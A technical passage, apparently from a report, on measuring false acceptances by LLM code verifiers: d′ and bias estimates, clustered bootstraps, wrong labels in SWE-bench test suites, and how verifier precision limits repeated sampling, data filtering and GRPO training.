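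The bell-curve formulas give no usable value when a verifier accepts every correct candidate, because r is then 1 and z(r) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of candidates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, applied this correction whenever a rate was 0 or 1. The correction can mislead when the two classes differ in size. With 100 correct and 900 wrong candidates, it gives the accept-all baseline a d′ of about −0.7, although that baseline's discrimination is zero. In such cases, reporting the raw counts without d′ is better.

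The two bell curves may also differ in width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with the probabilities that three small models assigned to their own answers to factual questions. Plotting z(r) against z(f) at many thresholds would give a line with a slope of 1 if the curves had equal width, but the slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. If a code verifier had a slope of 0.6, tightening the example's cutoff until f fell to 0.24 would leave r at 0.86. The formula would give a d′ of 1.78 instead of 1.39, even though only the cutoff had changed. A d′ calculated from one pair of rates is therefore only approximate, and a developer who has scores should measure r and f at several thresholds.

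None of these measures contains π, but all of them depend on which wrong programs are in the sample. Suppose the example verifier accepts 30% of wrong programs with obvious faults and 90% of those with subtle ones. If the sample contains equal numbers of each, f is 0.60 and c is −0.95. With the same cutoff, c would be −0.56 if the sample contained only the obvious faults and −1.46 if it contained only the subtle ones.

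Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give this dependence on the mix of examples as a reason not to compare c between benchmarks. They studied how readily language models decide that a situation calls for action, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. Across 18 models, a model's lean on their benchmark had almost no correlation with its lean on three of four others. For code, too, the safest comparison is between verifiers that judged the same candidates.

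### How certain the estimates are

Suppose the sample contains 200 wrong candidates and the verifier accepts 120, so f is 0.60. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035. The 95% confidence interval is f ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 60% ± 7 percentage points.

Verdicts on candidates for the same problem are rarely independent. The candidates often share a mistake, and a verifier that misreads the task may accept all of them. The intra-problem correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two verdicts are when they concern the same problem. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different problems, and 1 if all verdicts on a problem are the same. With m wrong candidates per problem, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

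design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the 200 candidates are drawn from 20 problems, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The sample then contains as much information as 54 independent candidates, and the interval widens to about ±13 points. With two candidates from each of 100 problems, the interval would be about ±8 points. Adding problems usually helps more than adding candidates to the same problems.

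The example verifier would still count as permissive with an interval of ±13 points, because f is so far above 1 − r. But an interval that wide could easily hide a real difference between two verifiers, or between two prompts for the same verifier.

The problem-clustered bootstrap allows for this dependence without an estimate of ρ. A program draws 100 problems at random, with replacement, from a test set of 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the candidates for each problem drawn and recalculates r, f and any other measure. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each measure forms its interval. The interval tends to be too narrow when the test set has only a couple of dozen problems.

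To compare two methods, the program evaluates both on each resampled set of problems and records the difference, so that an unusually hard set affects both. Campos and colleagues used this paired bootstrap with 2,000 resamples. They then combined its standard error with the variation between three splits of the problems, because training and tuning also add uncertainty.

McNemar's test is a quicker way to compare two verifiers that judged the same candidates. It ignores every candidate on which they agree. Suppose verifier A accepts 120 of the 200 wrong candidates and verifier B accepts 104. If A alone accepted 26 and B alone accepted 10, the test statistic is

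(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 7.1.

If the verifiers had equal false acceptance rates, a value this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Treating 60% and 52% as rates from separate samples would ignore the pairing and raise that probability to about 11%. The developer repeats the test on the correct candidates to compare recall. McNemar's test assumes that candidates are independent, so it suits samples with one candidate per problem. The clustered bootstrap is safer when there are several candidates per problem.

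### Why pooled ranking scores mislead

If a verifier produces scores, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarise how well the scores rank candidates. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold, so it measures discrimination separately from the verifier's bias toward accepting or rejecting candidates.

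When researchers pool candidates from all problems, most pairs of a correct and an incorrect program come from two different problems. A verifier can rank such pairs well by recognising which problem is easier, even if it can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem.

The same thing can happen with plain verdicts. A verifier might accept 80% of candidates for easy problems and 40% for hard ones, whether or not the program is correct. Suppose half the candidates come from easy problems, where the pass rate is 90%, and half from hard problems, where it is 10%. Most correct candidates then come from easy problems and most wrong ones from hard problems, so the pooled r is 0.76 and the pooled f is 0.44. The pooled discrimination is 0.32, almost as high as the example verifier's 0.35, even though this verifier's discrimination is zero on every problem.

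Campos and colleagues measured this effect for several methods of predicting whether a program is correct. The methods use a model's probability of answering "Yes" or its internal activations, so the results describe scores, not the verdicts themselves. In one test, the researchers fitted each method to programs in one language and applied it to programs in another. Pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, but it was between 0.58 and 0.64 when they compared only candidates for the same problem.

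They also trained a predictor on Qwen3-Coder's activations at the end of the problem statement, before the model had written any code. On programs in the language it was trained on, its pooled AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a predictor that used activations from judging the finished program. Within problems, the two scored 0.514 and 0.553, barely better than guessing. The predictor based on judging did better for gpt-oss, reaching 0.772 within problems, but it fell to 0.609 when tested on a different programming language.

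Pooled AUROC is still useful for deciding which problems need proper testing, but only within-problem AUROC matters for choosing the best of several programs for one problem. Campos and colleagues recommend reporting both. A developer who has only yes-or-no verdicts can calculate r − f separately for each problem that has both correct and wrong candidates, and average the results.

### Paired programs

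A first control tests whether the verifier responds to the fault itself. The developer takes a correct program, makes the smallest change that breaks it, such as replacing < with <=, and runs the tests to confirm that it now fails. The verifier then judges the two versions in separate prompts. The task, style and length are nearly the same, so only the fault can justify a different verdict.

A verifier that accepts both the correct and the faulty version of a program has made a false acceptance, and one that rejects both has made a false rejection. If it accepts both versions in more pairs than it rejects both, its false acceptance rate exceeds its false rejection rate on this sample, which is a permissive bias. McNemar's test on those two counts shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

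A verifier's scores are more informative here than its verdicts. Dong and colleagues' benchmark pairs questions about the same tool in two situations, one where it helps and one where it does harm. A model that ignores the situation gives both questions the same score, whereas a merely permissive model may answer "Yes" to both but still score the helpful case higher. Similarly, a code verifier that accepts a correct program and a broken one with equal scores has probably missed the fault. If it scores the broken program clearly lower, a stricter threshold might be enough to reject it.

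The developer should also include edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Otherwise a verifier that distrusts any unusual code will seem good at finding faults. Moon and colleagues' experiments with comments and variable names are controls of this kind, and a sound verifier would not have changed its verdicts in them.

Paired programs are poor evidence of how often a verifier will accept wrong code in practice, because models catch planted bugs more easily than natural mistakes. A developer can reduce this problem by instead starting with a wrong program that the generator wrote and making the smallest repair that passes the tests.

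### The reversed question

A second control is to ask the verifier "Is this program wrong?" instead of "Is this program correct?", so that "No" means acceptance. If it answers "Yes" to both questions about the same program, it has contradicted itself, and its apparent permissiveness may be partly a preference for the word "Yes".

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) tested 14 models with opposite wordings of the same question on four tasks, none involving code. In one task, models judged whether a text was toxic, then whether it was non-toxic. The average rate of contradictory answers ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B. Compared with the 14-model average, Llama models tended to agree with either wording and OpenAI models tended to disagree, but by less than 2.5 percentage points in every case. That average is not necessarily neutral, so a model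 that matches it could still tend to agree or disagree.

Dong and colleagues use the two wordings to separate permissive bias from a preference for a particular word. A preference for "Yes" makes a verifier look more permissive under the usual question and less permissive under the reversed one, so averaging the two results cancels it out. Suppose the example verifier has a c of −0.95 under the usual question and −0.25 under the reversed one. The average, −0.60, measures its permissive bias, and half the difference, 0.35, measures the effect of its preference for "Yes".

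Dong and colleagues tested 16 models this way. In four of them, an apparent reluctance to act was mainly a preference for the word "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after the correction. These studies include no comparable figures for code, so a developer would have to run the control on the verifier in question.

The reversed question may also change the verdict by hinting that the program has a fault. A request for a fix gives a similar hint, and Jin and Chen found that models rejected more programs when the prompt asked for a fix. The developer should therefore also compare d′ under the two wordings. If it differs substantially, the reversal has changed how well the verifier tells correct programs from wrong ones, and the average of the two c values no longer isolates the verifier's bias toward accepting or rejecting programs.

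## When the test suite gives the wrong label

The test-suite labels used to compute r and f can be wrong in two ways. Weak tests pass some wrong programs, and over-strict or faulty tests fail some correct ones. Either kind of error changes a verifier's measured scores, even though its verdicts stay the same.

### Two kinds of wrong label

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, contains a clear case of a weak test. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that changes how the web framework Django starts a database client. The new code has to put the password in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test tries only a text password, "secret", so 25 patches by AI agents pass even though they leave out the conversion.

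The same benchmark also has tests that are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

Some tests expect the wrong result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of a harder successor benchmark, found one such test for an operator called "is not one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false. The project later fixed the operator, but the benchmark had copied the earlier test.

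### How weak tests change the scores

Suppose the example verifier (r = 0.95, f = 0.60) judges 1,000 candidates, 20% of which are correct. It accepts 190 of the 200 correct programs and 480 of the 800 wrong ones, so its true precision is 190/670 = 0.28. If the test suite passes every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, it labels 280 programs correct, of which 80 are wrong.

If the suite's errors are independent of the verifier's, the verifier accepts 60% of those 80, or 48. An evaluator then counts 190 + 48 = 238 correct acceptances, which gives a precision of 238/670 = 0.36 and a recall of 238/280 = 0.85.

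The suite and the verifier may instead miss the same faults. Someone who forgets that a list can contain only negative numbers won't write a test for that case or look for it when reading the code. If the verifier accepts all 80 programs, the evaluator counts 270 correct acceptances.

| Measure | True labels | Weak suite, independent errors | Weak suite, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
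| Precision | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Recall (r) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| False acceptance rate (f) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Discrimination (r − f) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Precision rises in both cases. Independent errors make the verifier look worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, while shared errors make it look better, because 80 of its false acceptances now count as correct.

In general, if the suite passes a share e of the wrong programs and the verifier accepts a share g of those, then

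measured f = (f − eg) / (1 − e).

Here the shared errors hide only part of the bias, because 400 false acceptances are still counted. With a stricter verifier, they could hide all of it. Suppose a verifier has the same recall, but the only wrong programs it accepts are those 80. Its measured precision is 1 and its measured f is 0, yet 30% of the programs it accepts are wrong.

Shared errors are a particular risk when language models write the tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, had models write both solutions and tests for contest problems. The solutions did much better on the model-written tests than on the contests' official ones.

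### How over-strict tests make a sound verifier look permissive

In this example, a good verifier has no bias toward accepting or rejecting programs, with r = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The test suite rejects every wrong program but also rejects 25% of the correct ones, independently of the verifier's errors.

At an 80% pass rate, 800 of 1,000 candidates are correct, but the test suite fails 200 of them. It also fails the 200 programs that really are incorrect, so 400 are labelled as incorrect. The verifier accepts 190 of the mislabelled programs and 10 of the truly incorrect ones, so its measured f is 200/400 = 0.50.

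| True pass rate | Measured f (true value 0.05) | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Measured recall is 0.95 in every row, so the verifier always looks permissive. The effect on f is largest when most candidates are correct, so it matters more as code generators improve.

But over-strict tests probably don't explain the high false acceptance rates in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 94.8% of the implementations that the tests labelled wrong. Suppose a quarter of these were actually correct, and the model accepted them at its usual rate for correct implementations, 98.4%. Its acceptance rate for the rest would be (0.948 − 0.25 × 0.984) / 0.75, which is still about 94%.

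Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* measures how much this affected one real judge. The company, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, had a model score patches against a checklist without running them. On SWE-bench Pro, 152 patches failed the tests but scored above the average passing patch. A language model then classified each of these cases, using the official fix as a control. If the official fix also scored badly, the checklist was at fault.

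About 23% of the 152 were valid solutions that differed in design from the official fix. Another 47% were near misses, with the right idea but a defect such as a broken import. Faros AI counts the near misses in its judge's favour because the judge gives partial credit. A yes-or-no verifier would be wrong to accept them, so over-strict tests account for only about a quarter of the apparent leniency.

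### How common wrong labels are

Audits report several rates that are easy to confuse. In the example above, the suite passes 10% of the wrong programs, but 29% of the programs that pass are wrong. The share of problems with at least one wrong program that passes could be even higher.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 solutions that had passed the tests of online judges, sites that mark programming exercises automatically. They found wrong solutions to 43.4% of 939 problems, but 3,440 bugs in total, so only a small share of the solutions were wrong.

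Estimates of how often LiveCodeBench's tests pass incorrect code vary widely. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) did the same with 216 programs that models had repaired, and LeetCode rejected four (1.85%). The difference between repairs and new solutions may explain much of the gap, because a repair can keep most of an existing program.

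Ordinary project tests can be far weaker. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to reproduce 75 changes to FFmpeg, a video-processing program. The project's tests ran on 56 of the patches, and all of them passed. On manual inspection, only 10 of the 75 patches were correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. Many changes to such projects come without a test for the new behaviour, so a patch that does nothing can pass.

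#### SWE-bench Verified

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original suite. The new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The new tests were at first too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Leaving those tasks out instead would lower the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

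*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier audit of 877 passing patches. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 (8%) were wrong. Automatic comparison with the official fixes flagged 260 patches as behaving differently. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. For many patches, then, the task doesn't specify the correct behaviour.

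OpenAI looked mainly for tests that reject correct work. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that was not in the task description. Because o3 struggled with all of the reviewed tasks, 59.4% overestimates the rate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks still make up 16% of it.

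METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked maintainers of three of the projects to review patches. The maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. Many of their objections were about code quality, so this share is not a rate of wrong labels. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, only one of 27 issues had a wrongly rejected patch.

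#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

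*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked 100 random tasks and found weak tests to be the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. OpenAI's selection method may partly explain why its findings differ. Its first filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which over-strict tests produce and weak tests do not.

Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, checked SWE-bench Pro's tests on 30 random tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. But Datacurve used a language model to decide which patches were correct. If that model was permissive, it labeled some wrong patches correct, which made the tests look stricter than they are.

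### What an evaluator can do

The first remedy is a stronger suite, but adding random tests helps only up to a point. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give the probability that k independent random tests all miss a fault affecting a share ε of inputs as (1 − ε)ᵏ. If one input in 10,000 triggers the fault, a thousand tests miss it about 90% of the time.

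Running every line of the program isn't enough either. The tests had already run every line in 88.2% of the wrong solutions that Liu and colleagues found.

Tests built around known mistakes catch more wrong programs. Ma and colleagues had a model compare people's failed submissions with their corrected versions and write tests that separate the two. The model also wrote tests based on correct solutions. On 101 contest problems, the new suites caught 93% of known wrong programs, compared with 79% for LiveCodeBench's, but they caught every known wrong program on only 30% of the problems.

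A stronger suite must still pass correct programs that differ from the reference solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) turned inputs that exposed wrong patches into new tests, and kept a test only if the official fix and every patch not judged wrong still passed. Those judgements can also be mistaken. Two people checked 15 patches judged wrong in the audit, without seeing the audit's verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

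The second remedy is to check by hand a random sample of the programs on which the verifier and the suite disagree, in both directions. In the example with independent errors, the verifier rejects 42 programs that the suite labels correct, and 32 of them are wrong. Programs that the verifier accepts but that fail the suite can reveal over-strict tests.

Checking only the programs on which the suite and the verifier disagree cannot reveal the errors they share. In the example with shared errors, the suite labels all of those programs correctly, and all 80 mislabelled programs are among the 270 that both accept. The evaluator should therefore also check a random sample of the 270. A sample of 50 would contain about 15 incorrect programs, which gives an estimated error rate of 30% ± 13 percentage points among the programs that both accept.

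Reviewers should not see the test suite's label or the verifier's verdict, and they should be able to answer "uncertain." Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain cases in the results instead of forcing a decision. They cite a study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

The evaluator should then report π, r, f and precision under both the original and the stronger suite, using the same candidates and verdicts. If the stronger suite catches 60 of the 80 mislabelled programs in the shared-errors example, measured precision falls from 0.40 to 0.31, close to the true 0.28. Precision would also fall if the new tests wrongly rejected correct programs, so the evaluator still needs the hand-checked sample to interpret the change.

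### What formal proofs can and cannot add

A formal proof shows that a program meets a mathematical specification on every allowed input, so it avoids the error that comes from testing only a sample of inputs. A small proof checker verifies each step. A label of "correct" based on such a proof can be wrong only if the specification, the model of how the program runs or the proof checker is wrong.

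Amrollahi and colleagues apply this to a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. The function was meant to list the derangements of a sequence, the reorderings that leave no item in its original place. The old code compared each reordering with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so for the input [1, 0] it accepted [1, 0] itself. The repository's tests missed the bug, but a specification requiring every position to differ from the original rules it out for all inputs.

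That specification is deliberately incomplete, and a function that rejects every reordering would also satisfy it. So a specification, like a test suite, can be too weak.

Failing to prove a program correct doesn't show that it is wrong. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks with ready-made specifications, and 142 passed the tests. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of proof, the model proved 29 correct and none wrong, leaving 113 undecided. The researchers think most of those are correct. Newer models would probably prove more, but treating unproved programs as wrong would still reject correct programs, as an over-strict test suite does.

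A proof also cannot settle what a program is supposed to do. Chong and colleagues found a function in jansson, a library for handling data, whose description says it returns 0 for invalid input, but the developers' code returns −1. A specification based on either the description or the code would reject a program that matches the other.

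## What false acceptances do to selection, data filtering and training

A developer can use a verifier's verdicts to choose which program to submit, which programs to train a model on, or which to reward during training. In selection, false acceptances firmly limit how often the system succeeds, however many programs the generator writes. Their effect on training is harder to predict, because a model can learn from verdicts that are often wrong, as long as the verifier doesn't keep favouring the same wrong programs.

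### Repeated sampling stops at the verifier's precision

Suppose a generator writes N programs for one task, a verifier judges them all, and the system submits one of the accepted programs at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the chance of success, assuming the programs are independent attempts.

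Let s be the acceptance rate and a = πr the probability that a program is both correct and accepted. The verifier rejects all N programs with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. An accepted program is correct with probability a/s, which is the verifier's precision, and picking at random among several accepted programs doesn't change that. The chance of success is therefore

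(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Drawing more samples pushes the second factor towards 1 but does not change a/s. For the example verifier (r = 0.95, f = 0.60) at a 10% pass rate, a is 0.095 and s is 0.635. The last column of the table shows results for its mirror image from the first section (r = 0.40, f = 0.05), which discriminates equally well but is biased towards rejection.

| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Success with the example verifier | Success with its mirror image |
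|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 41% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.1% |

Drawing more samples can make up for a verifier's false rejections, but not for its false acceptances. With the example verifier, the success rate levels off near 15% after about five samples, even though a set of 20 samples contains a correct program 88% of the time. The strict verifier rejects most of the correct programs, so it does worse with up to four samples, but it does much better with five or more.

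Choosing at random among the accepted programs is no better than taking the first one, so a system may as well stop there. The example verifier accepts its first program after 1.6 attempts on average. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, which used the contests' public tests as the verifier, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success with 5–25% less computation.

With a single sample, any verifier that sometimes rejects correct programs lowers the success rate, because there is no other attempt to submit instead. Iyengar found this in a coding agent's published attempts at SWE-bench Verified, which a language model had scored without running the code. Submitting a lone patch only if it scored at least 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. His planning method, which came close to the best possible choices, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold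 for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold he tried. Success under that rule is limited by the precision among the highest-scoring programs, which can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted programs.

The limit applies to each task separately. On the earlier mix of half easy and half hard tasks (pass rates of 90% and 10%), average success with the example verifier levels off at 54%, below its pooled precision of 61%. Pooled precision is higher because easy tasks supply more of the accepted programs and so count for more. A system submits at most one program per task, so its average success weights all tasks equally.

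Extra samples also help less than expected from the average pass rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### When repeated checks lower precision

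A developer might try to improve a verifier by checking each program several times, perhaps with different models, and taking the majority verdict. Iyengar models this by giving each program its own probability of passing a single check. With many checks, the majority will almost certainly accept a program whose probability is above one-half and reject one whose probability is below it. Voting therefore removes random variation, but it also makes the verifier more likely to accept wrong programs that pass most checks.

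Write r₁ and f₁ for the acceptance rates with one check, and rₖ and fₖ for those with a majority of k checks. Precision depends on the ratio of r to f, so voting lowers the limit on repeated sampling exactly when

fₖ / f₁ > rₖ / r₁.

In words, voting does harm if it raises the acceptance of wrong programs by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Taking a majority vote over many checks can lower a permissive verifier's precision because its recall has little room to grow. The example verifier's recall can rise only from 0.95 to 1, a factor of 1.05. Suppose two-thirds of the wrong programs pass a single check 90% of the time and the rest never pass, which gives the usual false-acceptance rate f of 0.60. A majority vote over many checks accepts all of those two-thirds, so f rises to 0.67, a factor of 1.11. If 10% of programs are correct, precision then falls from 0.150 to 0.143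 even if recall reaches 1.

Suppose instead that half the wrong programs always pass and the other half pass 20% of the time. A single check again has an f of 0.60, but voting lowers it to 0.50, and precision rises to 0.18 if recall reaches 1. A developer needs repeated verdicts on the same programs to find out which case applies, because r and f from single checks can't distinguish them.

Iyengar tested the condition on two sets of questions, using published verdicts from eight language models and picking one of the eight at random for each check. On MATH-500, going from one check to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 0.507 to 0.534 for wrong answers and from 0.931 to 0.955 for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more (5% against 3%), so voting lowered precision on the pooled answers. At least six of the eight models accepted a third of the wrong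 answers. The measured success rate changed little, however, by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the result was the opposite. Nine checks cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four samples per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Neither set involves code, so a developer would need to measure the four rates on programs. The condition also concerns ordinary majority votes, and rules that require more votes to accept a program affect r and f differently.

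### Weak tests as the selector

Researchers first studied this limit on code, using weak unit tests as the verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs for HumanEval and MBPP until one passed the original tests, then used much larger test suites to decide whether that program was correct. They assumed the original tests never rejected a correct program, so the only errors were false acceptances.

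Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples, because their programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered programs. The effect came mainly from a subset of tasks with particularly poor tests.

The models are old, but the argument and the second experiment also apply to current ones. In that experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and counted no submission as 0. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though generating more attempts carried no penalty. It was sometimes zero for weak models when the penalty for a wrong submission was high.

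If a correct program is worth 1 and submitting a wrong one does harm c, an accepted program is worth P − c(1 − P) on average, where P is precision. This is positive only if P is greater than c / (1 + c). When a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, more than half of the accepted programs must be correct. At a 10% pass rate, the example verifier would be worth using only if c were less than about 0.18.

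Under this rule, the best policy for a single task is either to keep sampling until the verifier accepts a program or not to start. The intermediate optimum arises because the tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted program within the first few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where precision is lower. After some number of attempts, accepting a program does more harm than good on average.

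### Stronger generators and two kinds of error rate

Studies seem to disagree about whether stronger generators make false acceptances a bigger or smaller problem. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker generators have a higher "false positive rate". Iyengar, who reused their published HumanEval samples, found that the rate rises with the generator's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between strength and this rate was 0.97.

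Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Iyengar presents his result as a replication but reports a different quantity, f, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.

Both findings can be true because a strong generator writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose 10% of the weak generator's programs are correct, and 90% of the strong generator's. The tests accept 100 correct programs out of 1,000 from the weak generator, along with about 14 of the 900 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Out of 1,000 from the strong generator, they accept 900 correct programs and 31 of the 100 wrong ones, so 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

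A stronger generator therefore usually gives better results after filtering, but its remaining mistakes are harder to filter out. This matters most on tasks that are hard even for the strong generator. If its pass rate on those tasks were also 10% and f stayed at 31%, precision would be 0.26, compared with 0.88 for the weak generator.

Zhou and colleagues saw the same rise in f when language models verified answers in mathematics and other subjects outside code. For verifiers that output a score, adjusting the acceptance threshold may solve part of the problem. Iyengar compared how 19 scoring models treated wrong mathematical answers from two versions of Llama, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed,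 the count fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers, both correct and wrong, had scored higher overall. A developer who switches to a new generator should therefore reset the threshold, although this isn't possible with ordinary pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold.

### Filtering data for training

Developers also train models on programs that passed a filter. At a 10% pass rate, filtering with the example verifier would produce a training set in which 85% of the programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues warn that such mislabelled examples limit how much a model can gain from filtered data.

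The best evidence for a lenient filter comes from *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025). They used DeepSeek-V3 to write programming problems, solutions and tests, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different selections of the solutions and measured how many benchmark problems it solved at the first attempt. Each selection contained 70,000 solutions, so the lenient filter's better results did not come from more data.

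In most programming languages, the trained model did better when the filter also kept solutions that passed only 60–80% of their tests than when it required every test to pass. Relaxing the threshold or using a language model's judgement raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The language-model filter used GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick one solution per problem that the model judged correct. These solutions were about as good for training as those that had passed a careful set of tests, and better than those that had passed a simple set. Only about a third of each model's selections overlapped with those made using the careful tests.

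Leniency helped only when the tests were strong. On LBPP, a difficult set of human-written problems, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% lowered the score by 0.5 points with simple tests. With tests aimed at edge cases and poorly covered parts of the code, the same change raised the score by 1 point. A program that fails one of several demanding tests may still be mostly right, but one that fails a simple test often has a serious fault.

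Much of the benefit probably came from recovering correct solutions that the strict filter had rejected. When programmers wrote tests for a sample of the solutions, 49% of those that had failed the generated tests passed the programmers' tests. The strict filter was therefore making many false rejections, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Stricter filters also removed more of the hard problems. Requiring two generated tests instead of one raised the model's score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. In a separate comparison, training data with more hard problems beat data with more easy ones by 6 points. A relaxed filter may therefore help partly because it keeps hard problems, whether or not the solutions are correct.

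Wrong programs still make worse training data. Gureja and colleagues also compared a passing and a failing solution to each of the same problems. The passing solutions had passed 85% of their tests on average, and the failing ones 5%. Training on the passing solutions gave a score 3 points higher. With the strict filter in place, replacing simple tests with the more demanding ones raised the score by another 3 points. Gureja and colleagues don't report how many wrong programs their language-model judges accepted, so we can't tell from these results how permissive such a judge can be before the training data get worse.

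### Rewards during training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes programs, a verifier gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward programs more likely. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of programs for each problem, typically 8 or 16. Each program's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Programs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the verifier accepts the whole group, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

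Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how verifier errors affect this process. With large groups, the average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by

(r − f) / √(s(1 − s)),

where s is again the acceptance rate. The sign depends only on the discrimination, r − f. If it is positive, correct programs become steadily more common, and if it is negative, wrong programs take over. At zero, training has no direction.

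In this model, verifier errors slow training but don't change where it ends up, provided that r is greater than f. The example verifier has a discrimination of 0.35, so a generator trained on its verdicts would in theory end up writing only correct programs. Selection with the same verifier succeeds only 15% of the time at a 10% pass rate. Training does better because each step raises the pass rate slightly.

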